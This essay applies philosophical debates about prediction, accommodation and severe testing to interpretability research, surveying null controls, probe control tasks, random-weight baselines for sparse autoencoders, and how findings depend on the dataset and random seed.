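Suppose errors in measuring the spring follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The log-likelihood of a curve is then −3 log(2π) − S/2, where S is the sum of its squared misses and the first term is about −5.51. For the line, S = 3 and k = 2, so the score is −5.51 − 1.5 − 2 = −9.01. For the polynomial, S = 0 and k = 6, so the score is −5.51 − 0 − 6 = −11.51. Compared with the line, the polynomial's closer fit raises its score by 1.5, but its four extra parameters lower it by 4.

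According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober think it depends on the case whether it matters that Penny predicted what Annie accommodated. If both women propose 10 + 2x, they have the same theory, and it will do equally well in future however they arrived at it. If they propose different theories and we can compute both scores, we should compare the scores and ignore how each woman arrived at her theory.

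The history matters when we can't see the theories or how the scientists built them. Suppose we know only that Penny had the first four measurements and predicted the other two to within 1.5 centimetres. A straight line fitted to her four points would have given 19.5 and 21.4 centimetres, close to the actual 21 and 21.5. A cubic that passed through all four would have given 10.5 and minus 10, so she probably didn't draw the cubic. We can't draw a similar conclusion about Annie, because a line and a wildly swinging polynomial would both have fitted all her data.

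Annie does have the advantage of more data. If both drew straight lines, the standard error of the slope is about 0.24 for hers and about 0.45 for Penny's. Someone who knew that neither had overfitted should prefer Annie's line.

Douglas and Magnus think a scientist cannot compute the score and do without prediction. One of their reasons is that the score depends on how we sort curves into families. If we treat five coefficients of the polynomial through all six points as fixed numbers and call only the sixth adjustable, then k = 1, the score is −6.51, and the polynomial beats the line. But it is the same curve, and it still implies that a heavier weight will give the spring a negative length. The penalty works only if k counts everything the investigator took from the data, and we cannot check that from the formula. *Model Selection*, a chapter on Akaike's criterion, argues more generally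 that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts.

Paul Churchland made a similar point about neural networks, using the example of a network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If the network has too much internal structure, it can in effect memorise the training examples and then fail on new ones. But *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the finding that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still generalise well, which is puzzling only to people who expect simpler models to generalise better. Since the number of parameters is an unreliable sign of overfitting, it is better to test the model on new data.

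### Coin tosses and reliable methods

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gives a different explanation. In Maher's example, a subject watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reports the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Most people think the chance that he is right is about 1/2. Another subject announces the results of 100 tosses in advance, ending with heads. After the first 99 come out as she said, people think the 100th is almost certain to be heads.

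Both subjects assert the same hypothesis H, and the same evidence E supports it. Let M_H mean that a subject's method M produced H, and let O mean that the method had E as an input. Maher claims that

P(H | M_H, E, not-O) > P(H | M_H, E, O).

The reason is that 99 correct predictions are evidence that the subject has some reliable way of predicting tosses. Suppose that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing, and that the prior probability of a reliable one is r. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability 2⁻⁹⁹. After the successful predictions, the probability that the method is reliable is

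r / (r + (1 − r) × 2⁻⁹⁹).

Even if r is one in a trillion trillion, the probability that the first subject can predict tosses comes to 0.999998. For the subject who read the results back, that probability stays at one in a trillion trillion, because he would have matched the 99 tosses whether or not he could predict anything.

Maher proves the inequality from a list of assumptions and says that it can fail without them. For example, if we were certain that the second subject was guessing, her success would give us no more reason to trust her prediction of the 100th toss. The inequality can also fail if the experimenter has tossed the coin beforehand and chooses which version to run based on the result.

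The number of people guessing also matters. Eric Barnes extended the example to a whole community of coin-flip forecasters and found that our trust in a successful one drops sharply. If a million people each guess 20 tosses at random, the chance that at least one of them gets all 20 right is about 61%. People who heard only about the winner would think she could predict coin tosses.

Maher thinks chemists reasoned about the periodic table in the way his example suggests. When Newlands presented an arrangement of the elements in 1866, someone asked him whether he had considered alphabetical order. Looking for patterns among the elements seemed no better than guessing. After gallium was discovered, chemists became much more confident in Mendeleev's remaining predictions, although the number of known elements had only risen from 62 to 63. On Maher's account, this was because their opinion of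 the method had changed. Historians disagree about what persuaded the chemists, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Marc Lange replied with a case in which the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, and both subjects say that the 100th will continue the pattern. Here it hardly matters who predicted and who accommodated. He argues that a random-looking sequence seems to be an *arbitrary conjunction*, a list of claims in which evidence for one gives no support to the others. Successful prediction persuades us that the claims are connected in a way we haven't noticed. In the alternating sequence, we can already see the connection.

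This seems right, and it applies to labels as well as coins. Suppose someone describes unit 55 as a detector of cat heads, car bodies and bees. The description fits the photographs that suggested it, but it combines three separate claims. If the unit responds to a new photograph of a bee, that is no evidence that it also responds to cars.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If she designed her theory to fit a result, the design explains the fit, so we learn nothing about her aim. But when a theory she didn't design to fit the result fits it anyway, that is evidence that whatever led her to the theory was reliably aimed at the truth. White thinks such a theory keeps this advantage even for someone who knows all the evidence, because nobody can fully tell how reliable our instruments and our principles for weighing evidence are.

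### Support for a claim and support for a method

A successful prediction can support a particular claim or the method that produced the claim. If a unit labelled "dog" responds to a pug on a sofa but not to a horse, that label becomes more credible, but it doesn't follow that the same method labelled a thousand other units accurately.

To learn about the method, an investigator could choose 50 of the thousand labels at random and test each on new photographs. If 45 pass, the usual estimate is that between 82% and 98% of the method's labels would pass. She then has reason to trust the labels she hasn't tested, though she should expect some to be wrong. If she had picked the 50 most convincing labels instead, she would learn much less about the rest from the same result.

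The distinction also explains why Marsha doesn't need to predict anything about her desk. People have used tape measures on so many objects of known size that a single reading is enough. If an interpretability method had a similar record, the fact that it produced a claim could be evidence for that claim. Without such a record, researchers have to test the claim separately.

### Severe tests

Within twenty-four hours of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, there had been nineteen telephone calls claiming responsibility. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, notes that the calls had little credibility because they came after the first news reports. Yet less than a week later, investigators found the man who had rented the van by using evidence they already had, an identification number on a piece of truck chassis. Both the callers and the investigators named someone responsible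 after the event. But a caller could have made his claim whether or not he was guilty, whereas the number was unlikely to lead to that man if somebody else had rented the van.

Mayo concludes that novelty was never the real issue. What matters is whether a hypothesis has passed a *severe test*. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, gives two requirements. Hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if

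1. x fits H, and
2. with very high probability, the test would have produced a worse fit if H were false.

A hypothesis can meet both requirements even if someone built it from the data. Suppose a teacher averages her students' scores on a college admissions test and concludes that the class average is 1,080. The scores were bound to fit whatever average she calculated. But if the average were not 1,080, correct arithmetic would not have produced that figure, so the hypothesis has passed about as severe a test as possible.

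Mayo uses this case against Giere's argument, which she sums up as the claim that the fit is assured no matter what. The teacher's figure will fit no matter what the scores are, but Giere's argument depends on the false claim that it will fit whether or not it is the true average.

Some ways of building a hypothesis from data are much less safe. Leslie Kish described a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found a number of high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated pairs, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, and reports the best one. The probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Mayo calls 5% the *computed* error rate, which ignores the search, and 64% the *actual* error rate.

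Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo needs one definition of severity to approve of the class average and another to condemn the correlations. They suggested that once H is fixed, how someone found it should not affect how probable the data would be if H were false. Mayo replies that we should ask how often the rule that took the investigator from data to hypothesis returns something false. Calculating the average almost never does, while searching 20 pairs and reporting the strongest correlation often does. This reply seems persuasive, but it means that nobody can assess how severe a test was from the data and the published hypothesis alone, because the rule may appear in neither.

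The same standard applies to discarding data. In 1919 two British expeditions photographed an eclipse to see whether the sun bends starlight by the amount Einstein predicted. Two sets of results agreed with him and a third did not, and the astronomers rejected the third because they thought the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because the evidence of damage severely tested the hypothesis that the mirror was at fault. Robert Hudson argues that there were good reasons at the time to doubt that hypothesis. In either case, we should ask whether the astronomers would have concluded that the mirror was damaged even if it had been sound.

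By this standard, the shelter photographs tested "dog" severely against "cat" but not at all against "long muzzle". In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) says that a conjecture hasn't passed a severe test if people have done little or nothing that would have refuted it. She connects this minimal requirement with failures to replicate results in the social and biological sciences.

### Keynes, Barnes and Dellsén

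John Maynard Keynes thought that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that reason and the data together make a stronger case than the data alone. If she was just guessing, Keynes says, the fact that she guessed before seeing the data adds no support.

Howson gives this a Bayesian form. Suppose two general theories each have a prior probability of 0.2. One implies the evidence outright. The other has a parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which implies the evidence, so the version with that value has a prior of 0.02. The first theory and this fitted version both make the evidence certain, so the evidence leaves the odds at 10 to 1 in favor of the first. The advantage of the theory that predicted the evidence comes only from its higher prior. The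 fitted version's lower prior penalizes the adjustable parameter here, much as subtracting k does in Akaike's score.

Keynes and Howson have a good case against strong predictivism, but a weaker one against weak predictivism, which appeared later, because readers often can't tell what reasons a scientist had. If scientists who predict a result usually have good reasons, then learning that a scientist predicted her result gives readers some evidence that her reasons were good.

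Barnes builds on this thought, arguing that the important question is what evidence a scientist relied on when she *endorsed* a theory, whatever she used to construct it. Suppose she publicly gives a theory a high probability without relying on observations of some consequence N, and N turns out to be true. Her endorsement was a sign that she held background beliefs that supported the theory, and her success is evidence that those beliefs are correct. On this view prediction comes in degrees, since someone who says she is 95% sure has predicted N more strongly than someone who says 70%. The view also removes the worry about a theorist's private intentions, because an endorsement is public.

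Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that accommodation also has an advantage. A scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. One who has no hypothesis yet lacks that motive, because she can get a good fit honestly by choosing a hypothesis that suits whatever she finds. Dellsén's examples include Andrew Wakefield, who claimed that eight of 12 children had shown symptoms of autism within three days of a vaccination when only one had. Self-deception can have the same effect. After René Blondlot announced in 1903 that he had discovered "N-rays", which do not exist, more than 40 French scientists reported seeing the slight brightening that he attributed to them.

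Because reported data may be wrong, Dellsén uses a rule for updating on uncertain evidence:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | D) × P_new(D) + P_old(H | not-D) × P_new(not-D).

Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if the data D are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. Someone who is 95% confident in the data should give H a probability of 0.775, while someone who is 85% confident should give it 0.725. So accommodated data can support a hypothesis more strongly than predicted data, other things being equal. Dellsén accepts that other things often aren't equal and that prediction may have its own advantages in the same case.

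Fabrication should be fairly easy to expose in interpretability, at least when other people can run the same inputs through the same network. Blondlot's kind of mistake is harder to rule out. Someone has to decide whether a blurry photograph shows a dog, and a person who has predicted dogs may see more of them. A scorer who doesn't know the prediction has no reason to favor either answer.

### Many features, free labels and one good example

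A reader of an interpretability paper is usually like someone who cannot see how Penny and Annie built their theories. There is no agreed way to count the adjustable parameters in an English label such as "deception". The investigator may also have chosen the layer, the SAE size, the activation threshold and the wording of the label after looking at results. Papers rarely report how many features she inspected, or how many labels she tried, before she chose the ones she published.

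The risk of overfitting can be large when an investigator searches thousands of features. Suppose she has eight deceptive transcripts, eight honest ones, and an SAE with 16,000 features, none of them related to deception. She looks for a feature that is higher on every deceptive transcript than on any honest one. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight transcripts out of 16, so each feature has a 1 in 12,870 chance of passing. If the features are independent and there are no ties, the chance that at least one passes is about 71%, so she will probably find a feature that separates the transcripts perfectly but is unrelated to deception.

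A held-out test is a direct remedy. She tries the one feature she found on 16 transcripts that she did not use in the search. If the feature is irrelevant, it again has a 1 in 12,870 chance of separating them perfectly, and this time the computed error rate is the actual one. But if the feature fails and she tests another on the same transcripts, they have become part of the search.

Registering the hypothesis in advance guards against this. She writes down the feature, the label, the inputs and the score that would count as failure, and deposits the record where she can't change it. A reader then knows how many hypotheses went into the test and which choices she made before running it. If she also states how confident she is, her record is an endorsement in Barnes's sense.

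These precautions deal with chance and flexible choices. But if every deceptive transcript, old or new, is longer than every honest one, testing on the new transcripts cannot separate deception from length, just as another batch of photographs from the same shelter would not help.

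## Null controls: what methods report when there is nothing learned to find

An untrained network might help separate the effects of deception and length where new transcripts cannot. Its weights are random, so it cannot have learned anything about deception, but its activations still depend on the input text, including the text's length. If a probe separates the transcripts as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its success on the trained one is no evidence that the network has learned to represent deception.

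A *null control* runs a method where there is nothing learned to find, to see what it outputs. If the same output would appear whether or not anything had been learned, the claim of learning has not passed a severe test. "Nothing learned" can mean several things, since an investigator can randomise the network's weights, the labels, or part of the method itself. A result that passes one of these controls may fail another.

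### Attribution maps on networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to attribution maps for images. The simplest such map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class and x is the list of pixel values. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map. A map must depend on the weights in this way to be useful for debugging a model.

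In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until no trained weights remained. At each step they compared the new map with the original. Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative entries to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps showed no change however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, failed in the same way. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using any model.

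In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which they could do only by memorising. These networks were no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation maps did change this time, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and a person could easily have found them plausible.

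Some methods passed or failed depending on how one compared the maps. Integrated gradients and a simpler method both multiply a gradient by the input. On a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after many layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remained because of the multiplication. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, black pixels have the value 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is. The map will therefore have the shape of the digit whatever the weights are, although the signs of the scores may contain some information about the network.

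*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on how the weights are randomised. It also suggested that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case a map might change simply because it has become noisy. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. It used pictures with more than one object and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, so that a good map should highlight a different object for each. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random model. In a photograph of a single object, even a good map has little else to highlight, which may partly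 explain why guided backpropagation did so badly on the original test.

A method can pass the weight test and still produce worthless maps. For example, a method that fed the network's weights into a random number generator and coloured the pixels accordingly would pass perfectly, because its maps would change completely with any change in the weights. The test can show that a map ignores what the network learned, but not that a map which depends on the weights describes them correctly. Researchers still run it on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation for an image classifier called HiT, and presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses.

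### Random labels for probes

A probe is itself a trained model. When it accurately predicts parts of speech from a network's activations, the network may have computed them, or the probe may have learned to identify them from its own training labels.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) left the network unchanged and randomised the labels. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. If "cat" was tagged as a past-tense verb, for example, it had that tag in every sentence. There is no reason for ELMo to have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's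 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the real tags (97.3%), but its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it also scored 92.8% on the arbitrary tags. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the hidden-layer probe was more accurate with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

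Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). So its accuracy on the random tags was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, and that this might explain its higher accuracy there on the real task.

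The same figures raise a doubt about the method. If only the probe can learn the random tags, it should not learn them better from one layer than from another, yet it does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a more serious case of this problem. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this to the assumption that random labels leave the network with nothing to contribute. This seems right, since the probe needs word identities to memorise a tag for every word, and the network supplies them. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

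A control task is more informative when the researcher designs it to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe might score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they can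 separate successes from failures at the same position.

Activations can encode a property that the network hasn't learned. For example, a word's part of speech depends heavily on which word it is, and an untrained network also receives the words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property. Even if it is, high selectivity doesn't show that the network learned the property.

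### Probes on untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested this directly. One of its experiments trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of the language model BERT, and then did the same with 100 copies whose weights were random. If a probe on the trained model has accuracy T, and probes on b of the B random models do at least as well, then

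p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

estimates how often a result this good would come from a model with random weights. With 100 random models the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random models are enough to get below 0.05.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing. No layer differed significantly from the random models, although the later layers came closer to doing so. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because 1,000 reviews may be too few to detect a modest difference. But an investigator who compared the probe only with guessing would have reported sentiment in every layer of the trained BERT, and in a random BERT too.

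The comparison with a dead salmon is a little unfair here, because the spots in the salmon's brain came from noise, whereas a BERT with random weights does carry information about sentiment. The word "awful" enters the network as the same vector every time, and the random weights don't erase it, so a probe can learn that reviews containing it are negative. The probe's finding is true of the activations, but it would be wrong to attribute it to training.

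How much is left after subtracting such information depends on the property. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the test with parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers stayed significantly above the random models. A third experiment used the language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random models kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that stand for each piece of text as it enters the network. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. By the final random layers, this had fallen to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. Because the embeddings were also a product of training, the comparison measures only what Pythia's later layers add. Testing whether Pythia learned geography at all would have required randomising the embeddings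 as well.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

An SAE is trained without labels, so there are none to shuffle, but the descriptions given to its features are usually scored. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether this score would fall if the underlying language model had learned nothing.

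Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each. The first version was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings. For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 features. It then judged, from a label and a text with some words marked, whether the marks fell where the feature was active. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained model but gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

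On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control, which used a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, scored close to chance. Reconstruction error also failed to separate trained from randomised models in many settings. The control suggests that the randomised model's scores depended on each token entering as the same vector wherever it occurs. That consistency lets an SAE find a feature for a token such as "tasks", which a language model can then label.

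One feature in a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in Tony Stark, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions, and in the name of an orchestra from Starkville. The language model's label for it was "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A person who read only the label might have thought that the random network had a concept of authority.

One measure did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens (words or pieces of words),

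H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on "tasks" has H = 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has H = 3. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise. Trained models also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. If an investigator wants to show that a feature reflects something learned, one of these is a much better candidate than a feature with a high score and a single word.

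An untrained network may have sparse structure because its input does. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long vector of feature values, nearly all zero, and D maps it to a shorter vector. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines the same few features in new directions, so an SAE could still find them. Heap and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small random network produced fairly sparse outputs even from inputs without such structure. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

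Heap and colleagues' result does not hold everywhere. Bricken and others reported in 2023 that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers well, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random models when the models were small. Karvonen, Wright and others found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In chess, a useful concept need not correspond to a rare token in the input. So the score is sometimes informative, but a reader can't tell when unless someone has also computed it for a random model.

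### Random parts inside a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds the active ones together. The researchers trained SAEs on two trained language models, with one of these parts restricted. A *frozen decoder* kept its initial random directions. A *soft-frozen decoder* could adjust each direction, but only while its cosine similarity to the random start stayed at 0.8 or higher. A *frozen encoder* kept the initial random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature.

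The table gives their results for one SAE design on a middle layer of the model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Single-feature probing measures how well the best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether changing features can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French.

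| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on these measures, and that high scores are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

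The conclusion seems right, but "match" is too strong. The headline comparison takes the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across all designs and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs in each group, a difference could be real without being statistically significant.

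The editing score also has a high floor. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. The score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. We can therefore learn very little from the small gap on that layer. The gap was larger on the Gemma layer in the table, where the trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5 and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it.

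The soft-frozen baseline may be only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a direction chosen by training. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active, which the label score depends on. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. But raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves less than 10% of the squared length free, still gave 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on editing. Learned directions seem to matter less for these scores than expected.

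These baselines measure how much the SAE's own training contributed. They can't test whether the language model learned anything, because all the activations came from trained models. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will line up with a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues regard their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, three SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, while a fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7 to 9%. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that such results depend heavily on the artificial data. With 768 dimensions and equally common features, TopK's directions had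 an average similarity to the true ones of 0.81 for a dictionary of about 6,000 features, but 0.18 for one of about 12,000. Nobody knows which setting most resembles a real language model. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, but these failures don't show that SAEs usually find the wrong ones.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a broader lesson, that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. To say what is being estimated, they have to choose a range of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e is then

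L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

For a linear probe, the questions are what label each input has, the admissible explanations are linear classifiers, and D is the number of mistakes. Researchers should report how much error remains in the best explanation, how much the explanation varies with the data and settings, and which alternatives it beat. One alternative is to use random weights. Another is to rotate the activations at random, which keeps everything a linear probe can read but mixes the individual neurons, so it can show whether a result depends on particular neurons.

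*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to the objection that interpretability simply needs better methods. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. That seems reasonable as long as nobody later cites the hypotheses as findings.

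The harder problem is that several explanations may fit equally well. In the paper's small example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An investigator could explain the output by A alone, by B alone, or by both, and each explanation predicts every output correctly. All three would easily beat a network with random weights. To separate them, she needs a different test, such as setting A to 1 when X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0.

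The same is true of the dog detector. If the corresponding unit in an untrained network responds to a mix of dogs, cats and rabbits, that is good evidence that training made a difference, but it gives no reason to prefer the label "dog" to "long muzzle" or "grass".

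## Changing the dataset, the training run or the method's assumptions

If the investigator tested her unit on a second collection of photographs, she might no longer label it "dog". The network would be the same, so the change in label would come from the photographs. Researchers have also varied other choices made before a result, such as the text used to train an SAE, its random starting values, and the penalty it minimises. They hold the network fixed, change one choice, and check how much of the finding remains.

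### The probe dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) varied the text by running BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they chose in the final layer, they read the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most.

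The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the Quora dataset were questions about the meanings of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described someone taking something out of a briefcase or a pocket. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

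Neuron 221 was not unusual, since annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They found patterns just as easily along random directions in activation space. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute both results to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, so its top ten sentences come from a different place. Sentences that lie close together also tend to be about similar things, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction will probably have something in common. The number of patterns also depended on the annotator, as one found 23 patterns in 40 directions and another found 40 in 25.

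Some findings survived the change of text. In any one collection, between 23% and 30% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairings showed a steady trend in all four collections, compared with the 0.5% or so we would expect if the trends in different collections were unrelated. Some directions therefore seem to have meaning across all four collections, but far fewer than we would infer from any single collection.

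Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem with images. They took a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, first with labelled photographs from the ADE20k collection and then with ones from Pascal. One automatic method, which labels each neuron with the object it responds to most, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels for the two collections. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such neurons responded to both objects, as unit 55 responds to cats, cars and bees, but the neuron's score for the other collection's object was usually too low to count.

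Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained probes for 32 concepts on each collection. The probes detected their concepts fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect boxes if each relies partly on whatever tends to appear with boxes in its own collection. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k photographs, and only the Pascal explanation of how the network recognises a cornfield includes dogs. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This should give a better description of what a neuron usually does, but it won't show what the neuron does on unfamiliar inputs.

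### The text used to train an SAE

An SAE depends on data both when researchers train it on a model's activations and when they label its features, and the texts used at each stage may come from different sets. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs that were trained on two collections of web text for the same small language model, Pythia-70m, and found them alike in some respects and different in others. The paper concludes that SAEs depend heavily on their training data, and cites earlier work by Kissane and others with the same finding.

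The training text can matter for one concept even when it makes little difference overall. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) further trained existing SAEs for the model Gemma on chatbot conversations, then tested how well the old and new versions reconstructed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing a request. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original rose from 0.86 to 0.98, which means the share of the reconstruction's squared length that pointed elsewhere fell from about 26% to 4%. The two versions were about equally good on general measures of error, so someone using only those measures would have missed a difference that matters in a study of refusal.

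*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained SAEs on text that the language model had generated, because other text may be partly unfamiliar to the model. According to a later review, this made the features more consistent between training runs.

### The random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. The seed is unrelated to the language model, so a finding that changes with the seed must depend partly on the method.

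In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and the figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

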